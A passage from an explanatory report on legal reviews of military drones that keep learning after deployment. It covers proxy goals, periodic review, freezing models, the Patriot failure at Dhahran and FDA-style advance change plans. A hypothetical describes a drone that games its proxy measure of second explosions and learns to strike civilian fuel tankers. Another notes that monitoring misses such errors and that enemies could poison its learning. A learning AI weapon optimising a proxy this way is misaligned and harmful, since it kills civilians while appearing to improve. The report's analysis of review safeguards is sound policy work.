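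McFarland and Assaad later add the legal condition that learning counts as optimisation, and so needs no new review, only if it does not increase the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, the weapon must not learn to attack targets closer to civilians than its original review considered, even if it would destroy more targets that way. Learning that adds a new type of risk to civilians, or increases an existing one, requires people to reconsider whether the state is taking all feasible precautions in its choice of weapons.

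### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose the drone is meant to destroy ammunition lorries, and it learns from the results of its attacks. It can't see inside a lorry, so its engineers use a second explosion after the missile hits as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Whenever there is a second explosion, the program adjusts its weights to make it more likely to select similar vehicles. Civilian fuel tankers also explode when hit, so the program could learn to select them too.

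| In every 100 attacks | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ammunition lorries hit | 60 | 65 |
| Empty army lorries hit | 38 | 15 |
| Civilian fuel tankers hit | 2 | 20 |
| Second explosions | 62 | 85 |

The drone's goal hasn't changed and it has improved by its own measure, but it now hits ten times as many civilian tankers. With the legal condition, the distinction correctly treats this learning as needing review, because the risk to civilians has risen. Without that condition, optimisation would mean only better pursuit of a fixed goal, and this learning might seem to need no review.

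However, the condition is hard to apply in time. An alarm triggered by a drop in second explosions would not go off, because they have become more frequent. Someone would have to learn from wreckage or separate intelligence that the vehicles were civilian tankers, and by then the drone would have destroyed them. GIGA warns that such systems can learn unintended patterns without their operators noticing. Lawyers can therefore use the distinction to decide which changes need a review, but not to detect when such a change has happened.

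### Is a change the machine makes to itself a "modification"?

Lawyers who treat a modified weapon as new usually mean one that people have modified. McFarland and Assaad see no problem in treating changes that a system makes automatically the same way. The British rule, for instance, doesn't specify who has to make the change. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes legal controls for military AI, argues that learning in the field should trigger another review because the reviewed system is no longer the one in use. Counting only human changes would also let a state avoid a re-review by leaving a weapon to make a change that its engineers would have had to submit.

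The main argument against a duty to review weapons after adoption rests on the text of Article 36. Kwik finds it difficult to derive such a duty from the stages the article lists. Some commentators reply that the development of a learning system continues after its adoption. The American directive raises a similar problem, since it requires a legal review of any "intended" modification and nobody intended the drone to start attacking fuel tankers. But the Pentagon would have intended to field a drone that changes itself, so the sensible reading is that lawyers have to review the learning before it starts.

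A state could also argue that the drone hasn't been modified, because the lawyers approved a weapon that learns and any changes from learning are part of its normal operation. This is a good argument if the lawyers examined what the drone could learn, but an approval based only on how it behaved on the day of the trials doesn't extend to its later behaviour.

The hardest objection is that it is unclear when a weapon that keeps learning needs a re-review. A drone's weights can shift a little during every flight, and if each shift counted as a modification, the drone would constantly be a new weapon. Some researchers fear that learning could invalidate a review as soon as anyone uses the system. Kwik considers this fear often overstated, because changing individual weights does not fundamentally alter a program's behaviour, but agrees that the timing is unclear.

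The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) suggests borrowing a test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. Under that test, significant changes to a cyber weapon trigger a review, but minor changes that don't alter its operational effects do not. The commentary concedes that the boundary is hard to define and calls for greater diligence with learning systems because their learning may have unpredictable results.

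On balance, a change that a weapon makes to itself should count as a modification if the weapon then behaves materially differently from the version the lawyers approved. Testers would then measure which vehicles the drone selects, not how much its weights have changed. Buchan, who rejects continuous review, could accept this because a new review would still require a material change.

### Reviewing everything it could learn

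Reviewers could deal with in situ learning by assessing all of its possible results before deployment. McFarland and Assaad think a plain reading of Article 36 requires this. Reviewers would have to examine the learning algorithm, anticipate the events that could change the weapon's behaviour, and be confident that each new behaviour would be lawful. McFarland and Assaad doubt that this is technically possible except for the most tightly constrained systems.

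GIGA's stronger claim, that states cannot demonstrate compliance with Article 36 for any weapon capable of online learning, is too sweeping. If engineers restrict the lead to between 0 and 60 metres, reviewers can test that whole range without knowing which of 3.5 billion histories produced a particular lead. But no equally simple limit exists for a recognition program that can adjust millions of weights.

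Engineers can still limit such a program with software that confines a learning system to permitted, predictable and recoverable behaviour while it runs, as a Pentagon report quoted by McFarland and Assaad recommends. Such software could reliably keep the drone out of a town. To stop the drone from attacking civilian tankers, though, the software would have to recognise them, and if it could do that well, the drone should already have been using it to choose targets.

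### Reviewing the weapon in service

Because complete advance review is difficult, many lawyers favour further reviews after deployment. Vestner and Rossi, whose 2021 article McFarland and Assaad quote at length, describe how this could work. Regulators would certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios and acknowledge that the certification was incomplete. Developers would then monitor the weapon continuously and report to the regulators, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections. Vestner and Rossi expect this process to catch violations while the system is running and to give commanders a way to keep control of it.

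Monitoring only catches departures from a specification. If the specification allows a drone to attack whatever its program labels as an ammunition lorry, a drone that mislabels fuel tankers as ammunition lorries and attacks them is still following it, so monitoring won't catch the error. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), which surveys ways of validating AI agents, concludes that monitoring is necessary once systems adapt in the field but can't replace other evidence. Most of the monitoring research it covers offers local safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements and simulations.

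McFarland and Assaad also raise practical problems. Reviewers may not be able to reach the weapons during combat, and the necessary experts may not be available near the front. Each drone may also have learned something different, so clearing one doesn't clear the others.

Errors would be harder to spot if each weapon learned separately. In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, autonomous drones kill civilians because a regional clothing pattern confuses their software. Each platoon commander may dismiss an incident as an isolated accident, but combining their reports would reveal a pattern because every drone has the same flaw. If 200 drones had each learned something different, there might be no pattern to find.

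Researchers have been working on weapons that would report their own learning, so that users could tell when a review might be due. Such reports would help with scheduling, but they wouldn't show whether a drone had become more dangerous. McFarland and Assaad also want states to share their review methods and perhaps develop common standards. They are encouraged by the Geneva talks, where Australia and Israel have described their procedures and, in 2015, the United States proposed a document on best practice.

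### Why a later review can come too late

Suppose lawyers review the drone every 30 days. On day 3 it begins to select fuel tankers, and it attacks four vehicles a day. It will make 108 attacks in the remaining 27 days, and at the rate in the table about 22 of them will hit civilian tankers. With weekly reviews, it would make 16 attacks before the next review and hit about three civilian tankers.

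The lawyers can then ground the drone, but they can't undo those attacks or approve them after the fact. McFarland and Assaad recognise that periodic reviews could defeat the preventive purpose of Article 36, because the weapon may already have been operating in ways nobody had reviewed.

They therefore argue that periodic reviews would together satisfy Article 36, but only if each review covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next one, and the reviewers are sufficiently certain that the weapon will not go beyond that. The schedule then depends on how much the weapon can learn and how much legal risk its learning creates.

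Suppose reviewers allow a drone to mark at most 1% of civilian vehicles as military. It currently marks 0.4%, and engineers can show that its learning will raise this by no more than 0.05 percentage points a day. The next review is due within (1 − 0.4) / 0.05 = 12 days. If the armed forces wanted 60 days between reviews, the engineers would have to limit the increase to 0.01 points a day. If the engineers can't establish any limit, no interval is short enough to guarantee that the drone stays within 1%, and the reviewers should not allow the learning.

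Periodic review still requires reviewers to predict what the drone could learn, as advance review does, but over twelve days instead of its whole service life.

McFarland and Assaad list further safeguards proposed by other writers. A weapon should be hard to tamper with, and it should stop and ask its operator for input if it fails to perform as intended. It should also come with a record of its design and training that helps people anticipate new behaviour. Even good protection against hacking may not be enough for a drone that learns from explosions, because an enemy could teach it to attack farmers by packing explosives into abandoned tractors.

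### Forbidding learning in the field

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the model, which means its weights stop changing when it enters service. Kwik notes that freezing makes a system easier to test and predict but less able to adapt to new conditions and a changing enemy. A frozen drone could keep missing the tanks with tyres until its developer issued an update. Freezing also leaves existing flaws in place, including the one that made Kwik's drones misread clothing.

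Some states and organisations want broader restrictions on unpredictable weapons. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) reports that the ICRC recommends banning autonomous weapons designed so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Such a ban would probably cover a drone that freely learns what to attack, but would not necessarily cover a gun that learns how far ahead of a moving target to aim.

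A narrower rule would forbid learning only in functions that matter legally, such as target selection. The drone could still learn to save battery power or fly in strong wind. The legal scholar William Boothby, whom McFarland and Assaad quote, would also accept a system that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not one that learns to loosen limits that are based on targeting law. For anything in between, he would rely on testing. But it may be hard to allow only beneficial learning because, as with retraining, one adjustment can have several effects. A drone that learns to spare buses might become worse at recognising ambulances.

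The functions are also hard to separate. In Kwik's example, the clothing pattern confuses the software only from a particular angle. If engineers freeze the recognition program but let the flight software learn, the flight software might learn to fly lower to save power. The camera would then film people from a new angle, and the frozen program might make mistakes that never appeared in trials. A ban on learning in target selection should therefore extend to learning that changes the images the recognition program receives, unless engineers keep the height and angle within the ranges they have tested.

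For target selection, freezing the weapon's model is the most defensible choice unless engineers can show a reliable limit on what the weapon will learn before its next review. Drones can still record what they encounter, and developers can train a new version on the recordings, test it and give the lawyers a fixed model to examine. This takes longer than learning in flight, and the armed forces will want a new version every week if the enemy changes its disguises that often.

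## Reviewing frequent updates without weakening the review

Retraining a frozen model on the ground helps only if the new version reaches the drones in time. In a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a symposium in May 2025, the enemy disguises its tanks with tyres. Developers can update the software to recognise the disguise, but the enemy can then try nets or paint. According to the Lieber Institute commentary on the scenario, armed forces in such a contest may have to update their weapons within hours, not weeks or months. Reviewers can't finish a full legal review with new trials that quickly.

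### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Late updates can also lead to deaths. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

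The computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a Scud would appear next, it converted that count into seconds using numbers with only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tenth added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. An hour has 36,000 tenths of a second, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. The radar looked for the missile only inside a predicted area, called the range gate, and the error moved this area away from the missile.

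| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous running, a Patriot battery's radar would be looking in the wrong place. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected the system to stay in one location for only a few hours, and nobody had used it against Scuds before the Gulf War.

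The Army had known about the error since 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after the system had run for eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, and the shift grew in proportion to time, so the limit was 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. Army officials did not calculate this limit. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

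Correcting the software took five days. Delivering it took another ten, which officials attributed to the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. GAO does not mention a legal review among the causes, so the case is not evidence that lawyers delay urgent updates. It is better evidence that crews need clear instructions while they wait. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so an order to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 20%. Similarly, an army facing tanks with tyres on them could tell its drone operators to search for tanks by eye until the update is ready.

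Frequent wartime updates also predate machine learning. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War, and each installation required shutting a battery down for at least one to two hours.

### Faster decisions within the US Army

The Army reviews its weapons centrally, through its National Security Law Division. Under Army Regulation 27-53, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, its legal opinion becomes invalid and the division has to write a new one. In the Lieber Institute commentary, Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough call this arrangement a single point of failure that can't keep up with innovation at the front. They propose several ways to speed up decisions.

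One way to handle frequent updates is to let a unit's own legal adviser conduct a preliminary review. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers experiment with a weapon, and the division would complete it after the Army bought the weapon. During combat operations, lower levels of command would have more authority to approve. A local lawyer knows how soldiers will use the weapon and can answer quickly. But two brigades might reach opposite conclusions about the same update, and few brigades could test a retrained recognition program.

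The division could also review a base system once and let lawyers at a theatre command, which runs operations across a region, review later modifications. This would suit the tyre update better because a theatre command is more likely to have analysts and test pictures, and one decision would cover every drone in the region. McKee and Colclough also want the Army to define a substantial modification more strictly and to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review, a question they leave open. Retraining the drone to recognise disguised tanks doesn't change its intended use, but it can change the expected effects if the new version mislabels more civilian vehicles.

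The remaining proposal keeps decisions at the division level but creates a streamlined board that can set priorities and fast-track critical cases, with AI helping to screen requests. The board would make more consistent decisions than dozens of separate brigades would. However, the screening would depend on how people describe their updates, and someone could describe a serious change as "minor retraining". The board could reduce this risk by examining a random sample of the requests that the AI ranks as unimportant.

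These proposals shorten the wait for a lawyer, but they don't speed up testing. Even a theatre lawyer who can decide in ten minutes needs test results for the new version.

### Approving the process, reviewing the function

Gregory Allen of CSIS proposed in 2022 that officials conducting the Pentagon's senior review approve the way developers make updates. He feared that repeating the review after every retraining would make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. The officials would assess how developers produce new training data and how testers decide whether an update is reliable enough. They would also name in advance the new features that require another senior review. Developers could then retrain the program repeatedly within those limits.

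The 2023 directive reopens an approval when a modified weapon falls outside that approval's scope, but it doesn't require officials to draw up such a list. Lawyers could also use Allen's method, as long as they were satisfied that any version able to pass the tests would be lawful to use. The choice of tests is therefore critical, because a version could score well on average and still mislabel many ambulances.

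Colonel Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, offers a way to choose the tests in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). To the conventional questions about bans and unlawful effects, Copeland would add a review of each function that targeting law regulates. For the tyre update, that function is identifying tanks, and reviewers would work through the following steps:

1. Identify the legal rules that apply, chiefly distinction.
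2. Decide what standard the program has to meet.
3. Describe where and how forces will use it.
4. Obtain technical and performance data for the function.
5. Assess the legal risk in each setting, such as open country or a town.
6. Determine how much human control the function needs.
7. Confirm who is responsible.
8. Identify any problems with reliability, predictability or explainability that create legal risk.

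The method could save a lot of work on updates because reviewers could concentrate on the functions that have changed. They would first need evidence that the other functions are unaffected. For instance, if the new program draws its box around a tank slightly lower, the missile's aim could shift even though nobody changed the aiming software.

### How civil regulators approve changes in advance

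The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can avoid this by getting a "predetermined change control plan" approved along with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to include, and the August 2025 version keeps the same basic parts.

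A plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and it assesses their risks, including their combined effect. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes, all within the device's existing intended use. Manufacturers should keep test data separate from training data, set the pass marks beforehand, and compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If a version fails and they can't resolve the problem, they record the failure and don't release that version. Significant changes outside the plan, and most changes to the plan itself, will probably need a new application.

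*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when those data are missing. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The plan required them to show that version 2 was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1.

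Version 2 did slightly better than version 1. It detected 44.6% of patients with the disease, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the others, up from 86.6%. The versions disagreed about ten patients. Judging from the totals, version 2 was right about eight of them and wrong about two that version 1 had got right, so even this small, planned improvement introduced new mistakes.

Vehicle regulators focus more on how the manufacturer manages updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires a certificate for the manufacturer's update management system. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether the update changes the information behind the vehicle's approval, whether the old test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. It also records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it passed its checks.

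According to the testing company UL, an identification number links a vehicle's software to its approval, and it must be possible to restore the previous state if an update fails.

The European Union's AI Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider has defined in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A vague definition could allow almost any update, while a very precise one might not cover an update that responds to a new enemy disguise.

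Advance approval of changes is still uncommon even in medicine. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers could not identify why more manufacturers did not use these plans.

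### What carries over to weapons

Much of the FDA's method suits weapons. A fixed intended use corresponds to the scope of a legal approval. Separate test data and comparison with the original version matter as much for weapons as for medical devices.

The margins are harder to transfer to weapons. If a drone's program wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles as military, a 10-point margin like Fibresolve's could let a new version wrongly mark almost 12%. Medical devices also usually benefit the same group of patients that bears the risk of their errors, whereas civilians near a target don't benefit from a program that finds more tanks.

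Secrecy is another difference. Dabek and colleagues could study the FDA's plans because manufacturers publish information about them, whereas publishing a weapon's test thresholds might help an enemy evade it. But secrecy doesn't have to prevent inspection. The UN vehicle regulation lets manufacturers protect confidential information but requires them to show the authority enough for its checks. A defence ministry could likewise keep test thresholds secret but show them to inspectors with security clearance.

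An independent inspector is harder to find. The FDA doesn't make or use the devices it authorises, and it can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from its plan. A defence ministry buys, tests, reviews and uses the weapon. A testing office that doesn't answer to the programme or the commander would be a partial substitute, but would still belong to the same ministry.

The biggest difficulty is that an enemy can change how its equipment looks to deceive the weapon. Putting tyres on tanks can make a set of test pictures out of date in a day, whereas a fixed set of 300 patients can remain useful for testing a lung scanner for years. Testers therefore have to be able to add pictures, but a plan for a weapon should not let them remove any, because removing the hard ones would make the test easier.

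Errors are also harder to find after an attack than after a medical diagnosis. A doctor may learn from a biopsy that a diagnosis was wrong, but the attacker may never examine a destroyed vehicle. Medical regulators struggle to find errors too. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on medical AI that changes after approval, the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance because a decline isn't a reportable event.

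### An advance approval for the drone

Suppose lawyers have approved version 1.0 of the drone's recognition program for daytime use in open country, in the proposal configuration, where an operator approves every target. They could attach a plan like the one below to the approval. The numbers are illustrative, and real reviewers would have to justify their own.

| Part of the plan | Condition |
|---|---|
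| Permitted data | Pictures of approved target types from the drone's own model of camera, with labels confirmed by two analysts who haven't seen the program's answers |
| Target classes | Tanks, troop carriers and ammunition lorries only |
| New disguise | The program finds at least 80% of disguised targets |
| Ordinary civilian vehicles | It wrongly marks fewer than 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Civilian vehicles that resemble the disguise | It wrongly marks fewer than 1%, with 95% confidence |
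| Ambulances and buses | It does no worse than version 1.0 or the latest version |
| Version record | The exact weights, training data, all test results including failures, the people who signed, and the drones that received the version |
| Rollback | Each drone keeps version 1.0, and crews return to it if wrong proposals exceed a set number |
| Expiry | The plan ends after six months or ten updates, whichever comes first |

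When tanks disguised with tyres appear, the developers retrain the program on pictures of them and produce version 1.1. It finds 88% of these tanks and passes the test on 3,000 ordinary civilian vehicles, roughly the number needed to rule out a 0.1% error rate. Few of those vehicles carry tyres, so the plan requires a separate test on lorries loaded with tyres and on farm trailers carrying the old tyres that farmers use to hold down plastic sheets. Version 1.1 marks 9 of 300 such vehicles as tanks, an error rate of 3%, and fails.

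The developers add other pictures of tyre lorries and farm trailers to the training data. The resulting version 1.2 finds only 84% of the disguised tanks but makes no mistakes on 300 new pictures of civilian vehicles with tyres. That is just enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. If it also passes the other tests, a theatre lawyer can check the results against the plan and approve the update without a full re-review.

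A computer can run these tests in minutes. Finding 300 suitable pictures may take much longer, unless testers keep a large stock or stage the scenes themselves. If they can't find enough, version 1.0 stays in service and the operators search for disguised tanks by eye.

Some changes should always go back to the lawyers, even if the program passes every test:

- a new class of target, especially people;
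- a lower confidence setting;
- a different camera or processor;
- a new environment, such as a town, or use at night;
- a change in what operators see, how long they have, or what happens if they don't respond or the link fails;
- any change to the plan's own tests and limits.

The rollback can stop a bad version from making more mistakes, but it can't undo an attack, and the drone loses its improved ability to find disguised tanks. Engineers also have to check that version 1.0 still works with the rest of the drone's software, which may have changed since.

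### Objections

A plan that sets fixed targets, conditions and error limits for updates is similar to an approval for ammunition made in batches, where lawyers approve a specification and inspectors check each batch. Retraining is less predictable than making ammunition, so the plan needs broader tests and a lawyer who confirms that each update falls within it. If the plan approved "future improvements" in general, a lawyer could rightly object that nobody can approve a version that doesn't exist yet, and that test results could seem to replace the legal determination Article 36 requires from the state.

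Developers who judge their own work are a more serious problem. The researchers who evaluated Fibresolve included people from its manufacturer. Pump Court Chambers, a group of barristers, argues in an article for defence suppliers that a state's reviewers can't do their job without the developer, because the evidence lies in the system's design, training data and test results. It recommends detailed change logs and tests so that each update comes with proof of compliance. This would speed up a review but also let the developer choose much of the evidence.

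The government can reduce this risk by holding the test pictures itself and limiting the number of attempts. A program with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. If a supplier submits ten such versions, each tested on new pictures, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The version record has to include failures, because reviewers who see only the one successful result would not know that the other nine versions had failed.

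Lawyers near the front may also lack technical support. With a plan, engineers and lawyers can settle the difficult questions together beforehand, leaving the theatre lawyer to check facts such as whether the list of targets has changed. But a plan can't foresee every problem. A tester or local analyst is more likely than a lawyer to realise, for example, that farm trailers also carry tyres. At least one technical expert should therefore take part in each decision and be able to stop the update.

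In wartime, a commander who is losing soldiers to disguised tanks will want the update before the tests are complete. McKee and Colclough suggest giving lower levels more authority during combat, but that is when the pressure to release an update early is greatest. The drone's owners can resist that pressure more easily if operators can still find targets themselves. The owners can also restrict a partly tested version to places without civilian traffic and require the central reviewers to check the decision to release it within a few days.

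These replies are weaker for a weapon with no good fallback. If the Patriot crews at Dhahran had been unable to restart their computer, an incompletely tested correction might have been much safer than a radar that couldn't track the missile. An advance approval should therefore allow for emergencies, but the conditions should be stricter for weapons that search for targets than for those that defend people against incoming missiles.

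The limits may also widen over time. After a year of successful updates, a programme office might ask for a fourth target class, then for use at night, then for a higher error limit, and each request could look modest. Comparing every version with 1.0 controls drift in performance but not changes to the plan. Any change to the plan should require a full re-review that considers it together with all earlier extensions. An expiry date also helps, because the programme office then has to justify the whole plan again.

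### Has any state adopted such a scheme?

No state is publicly known to approve updates to a weapon's targeting software in advance under a plan like this. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) identifies the lack of standard methods as an obstacle to reviewing autonomous weapons.

Australia has come closest to advance approval. Its revised guide to weapons reviews includes Copeland's functional step. The Lieber Institute reported in March 2024 that the step would be on trial for the next 12 to 24 months. That period ended by March 2026, but Australia does not appear to have published the results. Copeland also describes a "governance stage" in which a state monitors whether a weapon remains lawful in service. Both the functional step and monitoring would make advance approval easier to introduce, though neither amounts to it.

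The Australian government convened a third expert meeting on reviewing autonomous weapons, held in Geneva and summarised in *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). In March 2026, The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) reported that a new defence policy commits Australia to Article 36 reviews of AI in weapons, but described the policy as more like a statement of intent.

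The central US process that McKee and Colclough criticise was still in place when they wrote in November 2025, and their proposals were personal views, not Army policy. The revision of Directive 3000.09 ordered in June 2026 gave the Pentagon a chance to adopt Allen's idea for senior reviews, but no public text shows that it has.
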